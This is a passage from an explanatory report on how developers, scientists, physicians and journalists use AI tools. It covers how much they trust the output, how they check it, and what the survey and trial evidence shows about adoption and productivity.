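Both decisions are reasonable given what she believes, but both are wrong. The unnecessary test wastes half a minute. Accepting a complicated change unread takes her 40 minutes longer than checking it would have, and writing it herself would have been better still. If asked about trust, she could truthfully say that she tests most of what the model gives her, because two thirds of her requests are for small functions.

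The numbers are invented, but the evidence suggests that real users make both errors. They probably trust models too little on routine, well-tested work, especially if they formed their opinion using an older version. For example, someone who gave up on AI-made charts a year ago would still be making them by hand, while Epoch AI now uses AI for part of that work. They probably trust models too much when checking is slow or inconclusive, as with complex revisions, long summaries and code that nobody tests for security.

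If everyone became more suspicious, they would check small functions more, but complicated changes might be no easier to check. The developer would gain more from separately estimating how often the model is right on small functions and on complicated changes. She would need to learn how often the complicated changes fail, for instance by thoroughly checking a few even when she is inclined to accept them. Ten would be enough to correct her. If the model is right on 70% of complicated changes, she has an 85% chance of finding at least two faulty ones among the ten and a 62% chance of finding at least three.

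## Do other professions show the same pattern?

Scientists use AI in much the same way as software developers. Many use it every day, most spend part of the time it saves checking its output, and in one small study none of the participants fully trusted it. Physicians and journalists also use AI widely, mostly for summaries, notes and transcripts, but there is less evidence on how much frequent users trust the results.

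The reasons for caution differ by profession. A developer can usually run code within minutes, while a biologist may wait weeks to learn whether an answer was right.

| Profession | What the model may not know | How to check an output | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Unwritten rules of the project | Run it, test it, read it: often minutes | The developer who approved it |
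| Science | Unpublished data and failed experiments | Apply formal rules to a proof; test a prediction in a laboratory, which can take months | The named authors |
| Medicine | Anything about the patient that is not in the record | Compare a note with the visit; confirm a diagnosis with tests or by waiting | The treating physician |
| Journalism | Unpublished interviews and what sources said in confidence | Replay a recording, call a source, find the document | The reporter and the publisher |

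### Scientists spend much of the saved time checking

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists for *AI in Science*, nearly half of whom used some form of AI every day. On average, AI saved them almost seven hours a week. Codreanu, quoted by Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, says 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it checking the output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a tenth is 42 minutes and a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes.

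These figures measure checking, and people may check for reasons other than distrust. The daily users also include people who use specialised programs, such as ones that predict protein shapes. The scientists came from online panels, and Hall notes that frequent AI users may be overrepresented in them.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. On average, the scientists followed up on the output after about a third of their requests, for example by asking for a clarification or a revision. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when the request required more expertise. They may also have checked many other answers outside the chat.

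The same project surveyed 251 of these scientists. According to a Chinese news report, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), 98% expected AI to speed up discovery, but about 45% said the time they spent checking or correcting answers limited its value. They had all signed up for the plan, so they were probably keener on AI than most scientists.

In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), climate scientists wrote an assessment with an AI assistant and then answered questions about speed and trust. All of them estimated that AI had made the work at least twice as fast, but 69% trusted it only partially and the other 31% did not trust it at all. Judging by these percentages, only about 13 people answered. The scientists wrote most of the final report's content themselves, using the assistant's text as a starting point.

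*How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026) describes researchers who thought aloud while working with AI tools. They built trust gradually by going through the logic of the output, and they used the tools only for lower-stakes tasks. Like developers, they complained that a confident tone hid how uncertain an answer was. They also limited AI's role in judging whether a paper was relevant or correct.

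### When a check takes a month

Checking a result takes far more time and money in some areas of science than in others. Codreanu points out that formal rules can settle whether a mathematical proof is correct, but that researchers have to test a predicted protein function in a living system. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes experimental validation as expensive and time-consuming.

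A model's reliability matters more when its ideas take longer to test. Suppose 10% of its ideas are right. A developer who can test each idea in a minute needs ten minutes, on average, to find a good one, while a biologist who needs a month for each test needs ten months. If 20% of the ideas are right, the developer saves five minutes and the biologist saves five months. A longer list of ideas with the same success rate doesn't help the biologist, whose laboratory is already busy. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, 41% of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

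A laboratory could ask another model to pick the best ideas before anyone tests them, but models have been lenient judges. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), language models proposed hypotheses based on the questions in recent papers, and 5,259 of the papers' authors gave them usable ratings. Three models then rated hypotheses on the same scale, and the correlation between their ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35. The models put almost everything in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists gave weak ideas low ratings. These models are now old, and an expert's opinion of an untested idea can be wrong too.

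The study also suggests how missing knowledge affects scientific work. Scientists predicted no effect in only 0.8% of the papers, and the models made such predictions even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the scientists predicted no effect, none of the models did. Bao and colleagues think one reason may be that scientists tend to leave failed experiments unpublished, so models rarely see them in training. A biologist may know from a colleague that three laboratories have tried an idea without success. A model trained without any record of those attempts can recommend a fourth, much as a coding agent can break a rule that nobody wrote down.

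### Scientists who program rarely mention tests

Scientists who write their own code are the most direct comparison with software developers. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 506 accounts that researchers, nearly all in the United States, gave in 2025. Each person described one recent task they had used AI for and how they decided whether the output was acceptable.

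| How they checked the output | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Looked at the results it produced | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a chart it produced | 16.2% |
| Used their knowledge of the field or intuition | 11.1% |
| Compared the result with a known one | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked another person to check | 2.0% |

By comparison, 65% of the reviewers in Rahman and colleagues' study ran or inspected the tests for AI-written code. The true gap is probably smaller, since those reviewers answered specific questions about their checks and the scientists answered in their own words. If a scientist wrote "I tested it", O'Brien and colleagues counted that as running the code rather than as using automated tests. But 28.7% of the scientists said they regularly used unit tests, which check small parts of a program. Even if all 14 people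 who mentioned automated tests were in that group, they would make up only a tenth of it.

Tests are harder to write when nobody knows the right answer. A developer can work out what a currency function should return for ten euros, but a scientist often writes a simulation because she doesn't know the result. Some scientists dealt with this by testing on data for which they knew the answer. One created two small data files with obvious answers and ran the code on those first. Another tried a statistical method on a smaller dataset with a known result.

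Others mentioned no check except running the code, as in 31 of the 88 accounts of debugging. Running code can confirm that an error message has gone away, but not that the result is right. People were more thorough with mathematical work, where only 7 of 59 accounts mentioned just running the code. One scientist admitted that "the more complicated it gets, the less I read it". Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in developers, who accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

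The scientists' confidence in their own checking also had almost no correlation with the number of checking methods they described (r = .05). It was higher among those who were more confident in the AI tool (r = .33) and among those more confident that they could do the task alone (r = .30). A person who trusts the tool may therefore feel sure of her judgement without having examined the output more closely. However, written accounts are a rough measure of checking and may miss a real connection.

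### More use came with more worry

Surveys show that researchers, like developers, have become more cautious about AI even as they use it more. The academic publisher Wiley reports in *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* (2025) that the share of researchers who use AI rose from 57% in 2024 to 84% in 2025. Over the same period, the share concerned about inaccuracies and hallucinations rose from 51% to 64%. In 2024, researchers thought AI outperformed people in more than half of the uses Wiley listed, but in 2025 they thought so for fewer than a third.

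Wiley concludes that researchers lowered their expectations as they gained experience. But it compared yearly surveys, so part of the change could come from newcomers who were more sceptical from the start, as it could among developers.

One result from the same survey supports this alternative. Briefly's *AI gets more 'meh' the more you use it, researchers find* reports that early adopters thought AI outperformed people in 59% of the listed uses, about twice the average for all researchers. If experience alone made people pessimistic, early adopters should have been among the least impressed. But they may have started early because they expected a lot from AI, and may have lowered their estimates since.

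Seniority again seems to have a separate effect. Springer Nature's *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026) reports that about 48% of researchers with less than three years' experience frequently used AI for gathering information and for editing, compared with about 34% of those with 20 years or more. In O'Brien and colleagues' study, scientists with more years of programming were no more or less confident in the AI tool, but they were more confident in doing the task alone. Those with less than about four years of experience tended to rate the tool above themselves, and more experienced people did the opposite. Senior people may therefore accept less from AI because they have a better alternative, even if they think no worse of the tool. However, the scientists all described a task they had chosen to use AI for, so the study probably missed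 tasks on which they distrusted it.

Bao and colleagues found a similar pattern when scientists judged hypotheses generated by language models. Highly cited scientists were less willing than others to pursue the hypotheses, though both groups rated them similarly for novelty, feasibility and likelihood of being true. The highly cited scientists may distrust AI, or they may have plenty of ideas of their own. Scientists whose earlier papers involved AI were no more willing than others to pursue the hypotheses, after accounting for their ratings. But publishing about AI is different from using a chatbot daily, so this doesn't settle whether use builds trust.

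### Physicians use AI more for paperwork than diagnosis

The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that over 80% of US physicians used AI professionally in 2026, twice the share in 2023. The association surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February, according to The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption*. The exact share is less certain than the growth. Becker's *Physicians’ AI use doubles in 3 years* describes the figure as covering "awareness or use", which is broader than professional use, and TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* gives 72% of 2,051 physicians for the association's 2026 survey.

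The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%. Another 28% used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 17% used it to help with diagnosis. A physician can check a visit note quickly because she was in the room and knows if it left out something the patient said, such as having stopped a medicine. A suggested diagnosis takes more work to check. If the record doesn't show that the patient stopped the medicine, the diagnosis may fit the record perfectly and still be wrong.

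Responsibility matters to physicians, as it does to code reviewers. In Healthcare Innovation's *AMA Survey* (2026), clear liability rules ranked highest among the regulatory steps physicians considered essential for building trust. By Lee and See's definition, such rules might increase reliance more than trust, because they can reduce what a physician stands to lose from a wrong answer without making a right answer more likely.

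AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results* reports that nearly half of the physicians surveyed strongly opposed patients using AI to interpret radiology or pathology results without a physician. They may doubt the AI, the patients' ability to notice its mistakes, or both. They also have a professional interest in staying involved.

The association asked the same physicians about both use and trust, so its data could show whether frequent users trust AI more. The available figure for daily use, about a third of physicians, covers personal activities, not medical work. The rise in confidence described in the association's headline comes from comparing yearly surveys, so it has the same weakness as Wiley's figures.

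### Journalists transcribe with AI more than they write with it

In *AI Adoption by UK Journalists and their Newsrooms*, Thurman, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Fletcher (2025) surveyed a broadly representative sample of 1,004 journalists. The survey ran from August to November 2024, so use has probably changed since then. It found that 56% of journalists used AI professionally at least once a week and 62% saw it as a threat to journalism, according to the University of Oxford's *Most UK journalists perceive AI as a threat, new RISJ research reveals*. At least 18% must therefore have both used AI weekly and seen it as a threat.

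The survey's abstract lists questions about threats, opportunities and ethical concerns, but not about trust in particular outputs. A journalist might see AI as a threat because it invents quotations or because it writes well enough to replace her, so seeing it as a threat doesn't necessarily mean distrusting what it writes.

According to Thurman's summary of the findings, 49% of journalists used AI at least monthly for transcription, 33% for translation and 30% for copy-editing, but only 12% used it for fact-checking and 10% for first drafts of articles. Checking a full transcript means listening to the whole interview again, but a reporter who quotes three sentences only has to replay those three. The reporter and the publisher are responsible for every claim in an article, and a first draft may contain one in every line, including some about events the model has no information about.

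### What slow checks change

These figures do not show that trust is lower in professions without quick tests. Among the climate scientists, 31% had no trust in AI, while 12.3% of Stack Overflow's respondents did not trust it for most work tasks. But the two groups answered different questions, and if 13 scientists answered, the 31% is four people. Even if those 13 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be between 9% and 61%.

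People don't necessarily use AI less when its output is slow to check, either. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use AI more than people in most other occupations, although some of their checks take months. People seem to be selective about the tasks they give it. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis of 207,049 research sessions with Claude, in which scientists used the model most where it already performed well, and not on the problems they considered hardest. The pattern looks similar among physicians, who prefer to use AI for paperwork, and journalists, who prefer to use it for transcription.

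The effort of checking can't fully explain these choices. A physician would have to read the studies to check a research summary properly, yet summaries are the most common use. The stakes may matter more, since a poor summary usually does less harm than a wrong diagnosis. Some tasks also come up more often than others, and hospitals and newsrooms may not allow every use. 许 reports that more than a quarter of the scientists on OpenAI's research plan had used AI to assess manuscripts, though many journals restrict or ban it in peer review.

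People might also skip slow checks more often, because skipping a long check saves more time than skipping a short one. The scientist who read less of her code as it became more complicated is an example, but the figures for physicians and journalists count uses of AI, not checks of its output. To compare the professions, researchers could ask people in each about the last AI output they acted on, how long they spent checking it and what would have happened if it had been wrong.

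## What does conditional trust do to adoption at work?

Low trust has not stopped developers from adopting AI, though it probably affects which tasks they use it for. Google has found that developers who accept more AI suggestions also submit more work, but greater trust may not be the reason. Employers may gain more by making output easier to check than by persuading people to trust it.

### Use kept growing while trust fell

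Stack Overflow found that the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, even though trust in the tools' accuracy fell from 2024 to 2025. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) gives a figure of 83% for 2026. The last increase may be partly due to a change in the survey question. Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow used to ask about AI in the respondent's development process and now asks about AI in their role at work.

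AI use is much lower in the wider workforce. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, 16% of US employees used AI daily in their role as of August 2026, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. By early October the figure had reached 24.6%, according to a chart of the same survey in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

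The Census figures are lower than Gallup's 53% partly because they count businesses, so a shop with three employees counts as much as a bank with 30,000. Larger firms are more likely to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated from the October data that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which also draws on Census data, found that 57% of firms that use AI did so in three or fewer business functions, such as sales.

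These figures measure use, so they can't show how much distrust holds adoption back outside software. Other causes probably matter too. Gallup found that employees whose managers actively support AI were nearly twice as likely to use it frequently, although managers may give more support in jobs where AI is more useful.

### Which tasks developers give to AI

Stack Overflow found that about two thirds of developers who use AI for development generate code with it in areas they already know, while only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live production systems. The table combines Stack Overflow's figures for three tasks with Ardan Labs' figures for three more. Ardan Labs' figures for the first two tasks are slightly higher than Stack Overflow's, so its other figures may also be a little high by comparison.

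| Task | Developers who use AI for it | How they can check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Write code in a familiar area | 67% | Read it and run the tests |
| Debug code | 61% | See whether the fault is gone |
| Answer simple technical questions | 59% | Try the answer or look it up |
| Write or improve tests | 58% | Run them and read what they test |
| Understand a new codebase | 50% | Ask someone who knows it |
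| Deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems | 20% | Try the change on a copy, or watch the live system |

The low figure for production systems is consistent with developers being cautious where mistakes can do serious harm. Someone can catch a faulty function in a pull request, but a wrong command on a live system can take the service down immediately.

But fewer developers run production systems than write code. *What Guides Our Choices?* (Choudhuri, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 238 developers at GitHub and Microsoft. About 94% had programming among their responsibilities, but only 38% had DevOps, which includes releasing and running software. If Stack Overflow's respondents had the same mix of duties, and only people with a duty used AI for it, about 72% of those who program would use AI to write familiar code, and 53% of those who run systems would use AI for that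 work. The gap would shrink from 47 points to 19. Some of the remaining gap could come from employers who don't give AI tools access to live systems.

Two other results don't fit a simple link between trust and use. Half of the developers use AI to understand a new codebase, although newcomers can't easily tell when an explanation is wrong. They may have no faster way to learn the code. According to Ardan Labs, 46% neither use AI for communication nor plan to, although anyone can check an email by reading it. Some people probably prefer to write their own emails.

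### Do developers who trust AI get more done?

In their 2024 article for DORA, Storer and colleagues write that "developers who trust gen AI more are more productive". Their main evidence comes from Google's logs of a tool that suggests code as developers type. Developers who frequently accepted the tool's suggestions submitted more change lists (Google's equivalent of pull requests) and spent less time looking for information than developers who rarely accepted them.

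The difference remained after the researchers controlled for job level, tenure, programming language and type of development. This makes some explanations less likely, such as senior staff both accepting more suggestions and submitting more code. They also controlled for the number of change lists, which is puzzling because that is one of the outcomes. They may have meant the number from an earlier period, which would make the comparison fairer. The article doesn't give the size of the difference.

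Even with these controls, a developer may accept more suggestions because the tool suits her work better. Suppose two developers have the same job level and use the same programming language. One builds standard web forms, and 40 of the 100 suggestions she sees are right. The other works on an unusual scheduling system, and only 15 of his 100 are right. Both read every suggestion and accept only the right ones. She accepts more, saves more time and submits more changes, so she would look more trusting in the log study, even though they trust the tool equally.

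Cause and effect could also run the other way. A developer with many changes to finish may accept suggestions more readily to save time, and one who finishes a lot of work with the tool may come to trust it. More change lists don't necessarily mean more useful work, because a developer can split the same work into smaller pieces or submit code that needs repair later.

To test whether trust itself matters, researchers could show a random half of developers accurate figures on how often the tool is right for their kind of work. If trust and output both rose in that half, the case that trust matters would be much stronger. Butler and colleagues' trial didn't test this because it randomly assigned use of the tool, not the accuracy figures.

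Some developers report benefits from AI without trusting it much. In DORA's 2024 survey, 75% said AI had improved their productivity, and 39% had little or no trust in it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% of them gave both answers.

Engineering Enablement's *Why developers lose trust in AI tools* summarises another Google study, which grouped developers by how much they trusted AI and how productive they felt. The researchers collected over 1,000 survey comments and interviewed some developers in more depth. Developers with high trust and high productivity forgave wrong suggestions because many small benefits added up. Those with low trust and high productivity expected more from AI, and wrong suggestions disrupted them more. Those with high trust and low productivity hoped for larger benefits as the technology matured. Trust in AI and feeling productive therefore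 don't always go together, though the summary doesn't show how common each combination is.

InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian, in which the share of developers who reported saving at least ten hours a week with AI fell from 68% to 26% in a year. A change in who answered could explain part of the drop. Engineering leaders said they spent more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did, so AI may save time for one person while creating work for another.

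The benefits have been harder to find for whole companies. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) found that the 9% of US workers who said AI saved them at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Neither result shows whether the people or firms that benefited most also trusted AI more.

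### What goes with trust, and what goes with use

Choudhuri and colleagues used their survey to find which features of AI tools are associated with developers' trust. GitHub and Microsoft sent the survey to team leads in early 2024 and asked them to pass it on. The researchers kept 238 of 343 responses after removing incomplete and careless ones. They measured trust with four statements and asked about 17 possible influences drawn from earlier interviews with software engineers.

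They first looked for questions that people answered in similar ways and combined these into broader factors. They then estimated how strongly each factor was associated with trust. Three factors mattered:

- **System and output quality:** the tool is accurate, performs well, follows secure practices, presents its output well and suits the developer's way of working.
- **Functional value:** it has clear practical benefits and helps the developer learn.
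- **Goal maintenance:** it keeps to what the developer is trying to achieve. An agent that rewrites the refund system when asked to fix a rounding error would fail here.

A fourth factor, which included ease of use, is not among those they report as significant.

Developers who trusted AI more also had a stronger intention to use it at work. So did those who enjoyed technology for its own sake, felt more capable with computers than their peers, or were more willing to take risks. Intention in turn correlated with reported use. Two developers who trust a tool equally may therefore differ in how much they intend to use it.

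*What Needs Attention?* (Choudhuri, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2025), a second paper on the same survey, compared how much each factor mattered with how well developers thought current tools did on it. Output quality and goal maintenance mattered a great deal, but developers rated the tools poorly on both. Their complaints included security and accuracy in context, so a tool that is only easier to use would probably not satisfy them.

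Both papers rely on answers people gave at a single point in time. Good output may build trust, but people who already trust a tool may also rate its output more generously. The respondents worked for GitHub, which sells Copilot, and its parent company, Microsoft, so they may differ from developers elsewhere. The tools have also improved a great deal since early 2024.

The researchers also dropped several questions that didn't fit clearly into a factor, including those about help with validating output and control over how to use it. The final models therefore don't test whether these matter for trust.

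### Why an accurate model could still meet resistance

In *Concerns beyond the accuracy of AI output*, Storer (2025) reports on interviews of about 90 minutes each with eight development professionals about their worries other than accuracy. Five people worried about data privacy and five about losing their skills. Four worried about job losses, four about malicious use and four about damage to the culture of software development.

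The privacy worries came partly from distrust of companies, which more accurate answers would not reduce. Some participants feared that a vendor would train its models on their code even though their employer's contract ruled this out. One suspected that the terms left a loophole.

People who worried about their skills feared that they would no longer be able to do their job, or pass an interview, without AI. Developers who rarely write code themselves may also eventually get worse at checking it for faults. The participants who mentioned job losses didn't fear for their own jobs. Concerns about culture included who gets credit. One person wanted to know who had come up with a clever solution, partly because that might be someone to hire or consult.

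Storer asked specifically for concerns other than accuracy, so, unsurprisingly, everyone had at least one. Eight interviews can't show how common these worries are or whether they make people use AI less. Larger surveys suggest that some of them are widespread. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 81% of respondents had security and privacy concerns about AI agents, and more than half said cost kept them from using some AI tools, as The Decoder reported. JetBrains' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes fears of losing control and a wish to keep feeling professionally competent.

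### Which advice to employers has good evidence?

Storer and colleagues recommended five ways to increase developers' trust in AI. Employers should have a clear policy on its use, strengthen testing and code review, let people practise, encourage AI use without forcing it on anyone, and help developers imagine their future role. Most of the evidence consists of correlations and interviews, and they reported no trial of any of the five recommendations.

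DORA found that people who thought their organisation was open about its use of AI trusted AI more. This may be because well-run organisations have both open policies and better tools. In interviews, though, most participants weren't sure whether their employer had an AI policy. Employers have good reason to make this clear whatever the effect on trust, because developers need to know whether they may paste customer data into a chatbot.

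The case for testing and review is the strongest, although the evidence that they raise trust is again a correlation. If 5% of AI-written changes contain a fault and the tests catch four fifths of them, only 1% of changes reach customers with a fault. Developers then have good reason to rely more on the process, even though the model is no better. But DORA measured how rigorous people thought their checks were, so a company with hundreds of weak tests could score well and still release faulty code.

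DORA also recommends that developers practice using the model in their preferred programming language. They can spot more of its errors there, so their trust may fall, which would still be useful if they had expected too much.

Storer and colleagues report that encouragement from leaders appears to increase AI use, and that people trust AI more when they control which tasks it does. Self-selection could explain some of this, but voluntary use also has an advantage because a developer who must use AI for everything can't avoid the tasks it does badly.

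The advice about future roles is based mainly on fears of unemployment reported in interviews and surveys. Helping people plan their careers may be worthwhile, but it doesn't help them judge whether a piece of code is correct.

### Control over what the tool suggests

In work summarised by Engineering Enablement, Google researchers also proposed that toolmakers let developers choose how often they see suggestions and what confidence level a suggestion must reach before it appears.

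Suppose a tool makes 100 suggestions and assigns high confidence to 50 of them. Of those 50, 40 are right, compared with 15 of the other 50. A developer who hides the low-confidence suggestions sees 10 wrong ones instead of 45, and the share that are right rises from 55% to 80%, but she also loses 15 correct suggestions. That may suit someone who finds errors disruptive, while a colleague who minds them less may prefer to see all 100.

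In this example, hiding suggestions gives her a good reason to trust the rest more, but only because the tool's confidence is a useful guide to its accuracy. The researchers warned that confidence levels are hard to explain without creating unrealistic expectations, and that many developers never change the default settings. The newsletter says Google tested several designs but doesn't report whether they improved trust or productivity.

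### A review tool that points to the risky parts

In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) from Lund University and JetBrains asked 17 developers to help design a tool for checking AI-written changes that span several files. All 17 had used AI coding assistants at least weekly for three months or more and had reviewed AI-written changes to at least three files. Most used AI tools daily, and over 70% had more than six years of professional experience.

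In the first workshop, participants wrote 64 notes about problems they had when reviewing such changes. They sorted these into four groups (trust, lack of control, quality and user interface) and voted on which were easy, annoying or dangerous. Trust received 12 of the 17 votes for "dangerous", and lack of control received the other five.

The researchers later sorted the notes into 12 narrower topics. Broken code was the most common, with 13 notes, followed by code that didn't match the developer's intent, with eight. Lack of trust had five and excessive trust had two. The researchers set the two largest topics aside because they thought toolmakers should deal with them when the AI writes the code, not during review. Their conclusion that the central problem is deciding how much to trust each part depends partly on leaving those topics out.

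The problem they describe is still a real one, because an agent's uniform confidence leaves reviewers to read every line.

Seven of the 17 returned for a second workshop, where they sketched a better tool with paper mock-ups and craft materials. They proposed reviewing a change at three levels:

| Level | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Overview | Diagrams of the change, a guided explanation of the choices behind it, and how much text the model processed and produced for each part |
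| File analysis | Risk ratings for files and lines, a second model's verdict in the form of traffic lights, and limits on what the agent can do |
| Code snippets | The smallest groups of edits that work on their own, each linked to the relevant part of the request and the model's reasoning |

The risk ratings depend on how often people have changed a file or line before, and code that has rarely changed counts as riskier to edit. In the online shop, this would draw attention to an old rounding rule that nobody has touched for years. It could also give a low rating to payment code that the team edits every week, even though a mistake there would be just as serious. The traffic lights come from another language model, which can also make mistakes. The researchers therefore want the tool to present its verdicts as probabilities and leave the decision to the reviewer.

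A professional designer turned the sketches into a prototype that used prepared content instead of a running model. The researchers showed an animated demonstration of it in an online survey. They received 97 responses but discarded 54 that appeared to come from language models, based on signs such as completion times, similar answers and traces of prompts. Of the remaining 43 people, 91% used AI tools at least several times a week.

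On a five-point scale, respondents rated the overview 3.50 on average, the file analysis 3.69 and the code snippets 3.91. About 72% said they would use such a tool, and 67% thought it would help them judge whether AI-written changes were trustworthy. Compared with their current tools, 63% expected to need less effort to review changes and 52% to decide what to trust. Several people were sceptical about showing the agent's limits, because developers usually set those before the agent starts work.

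The 63% is about 27 of the 43 respondents, who expected less effort after watching a demonstration. About 15 of the 43 had taken part in the earlier workshops, so some were rating a tool they had helped to design. If all 15 expected less effort, only about 12 of the other 28 (43%) did. Expectations can also be badly wrong. In METR's 2025 trial, developers expected AI to save them time, but it slowed them down.

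The tool's usefulness depends on how accurate its risk signals are. Suppose a change of 1,000 lines contains ten faults, and the tool marks 200 lines as risky. If those lines contain seven of the faults, a reviewer who reads only them can find most of the faults in about a fifth of the time. If the signals are no better than chance, the marked lines contain about two faults, and she misses the other eight. She would report less effort in both cases. A proper test would have to plant known faults in real changes and compare the time reviewers need and the faults they find, with and without the tool.

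### Why checking can remain a good habit

An employer can raise trust without making AI any more reliable, for example by choosing a tool with a more confident tone. Justified trust is harder to raise, because the model or the checks around it have to improve, or users have to learn something true about them. An employer who measures success by a trust score or an acceptance rate can't tell whether the trust is justified.

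Teams also review code from colleagues they trust. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues note that, besides finding faults, code review helps people share knowledge, discuss the design and learn from each other. A team that stopped reviewing AI-written code because the model rarely made mistakes could lose these benefits and end up with a codebase that nobody understands well.

People also find out that a model has changed by checking its work. Suppose a team accepts 200 low-risk changes a month from a model and thoroughly checks 20 of them, chosen at random. If a new version raises the error rate from 1% to 15%, the team has a 96% chance of finding at least one fault among the 20, assuming its checks reveal every fault. If the rate stays at 1%, the chance is 18%. Finding one fault would be a good reason to check more of the others. A team that had stopped checking might first hear about the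 higher error rate from its customers.

The team in this example could inspect every change to its payment system closely and check only a sample of the low-risk ones. Checking everything with equal care would be a poor rule because it would leave less time for the riskiest changes. Over time, the team could also use the sample to judge whether it is safe to check fewer low-risk changes.
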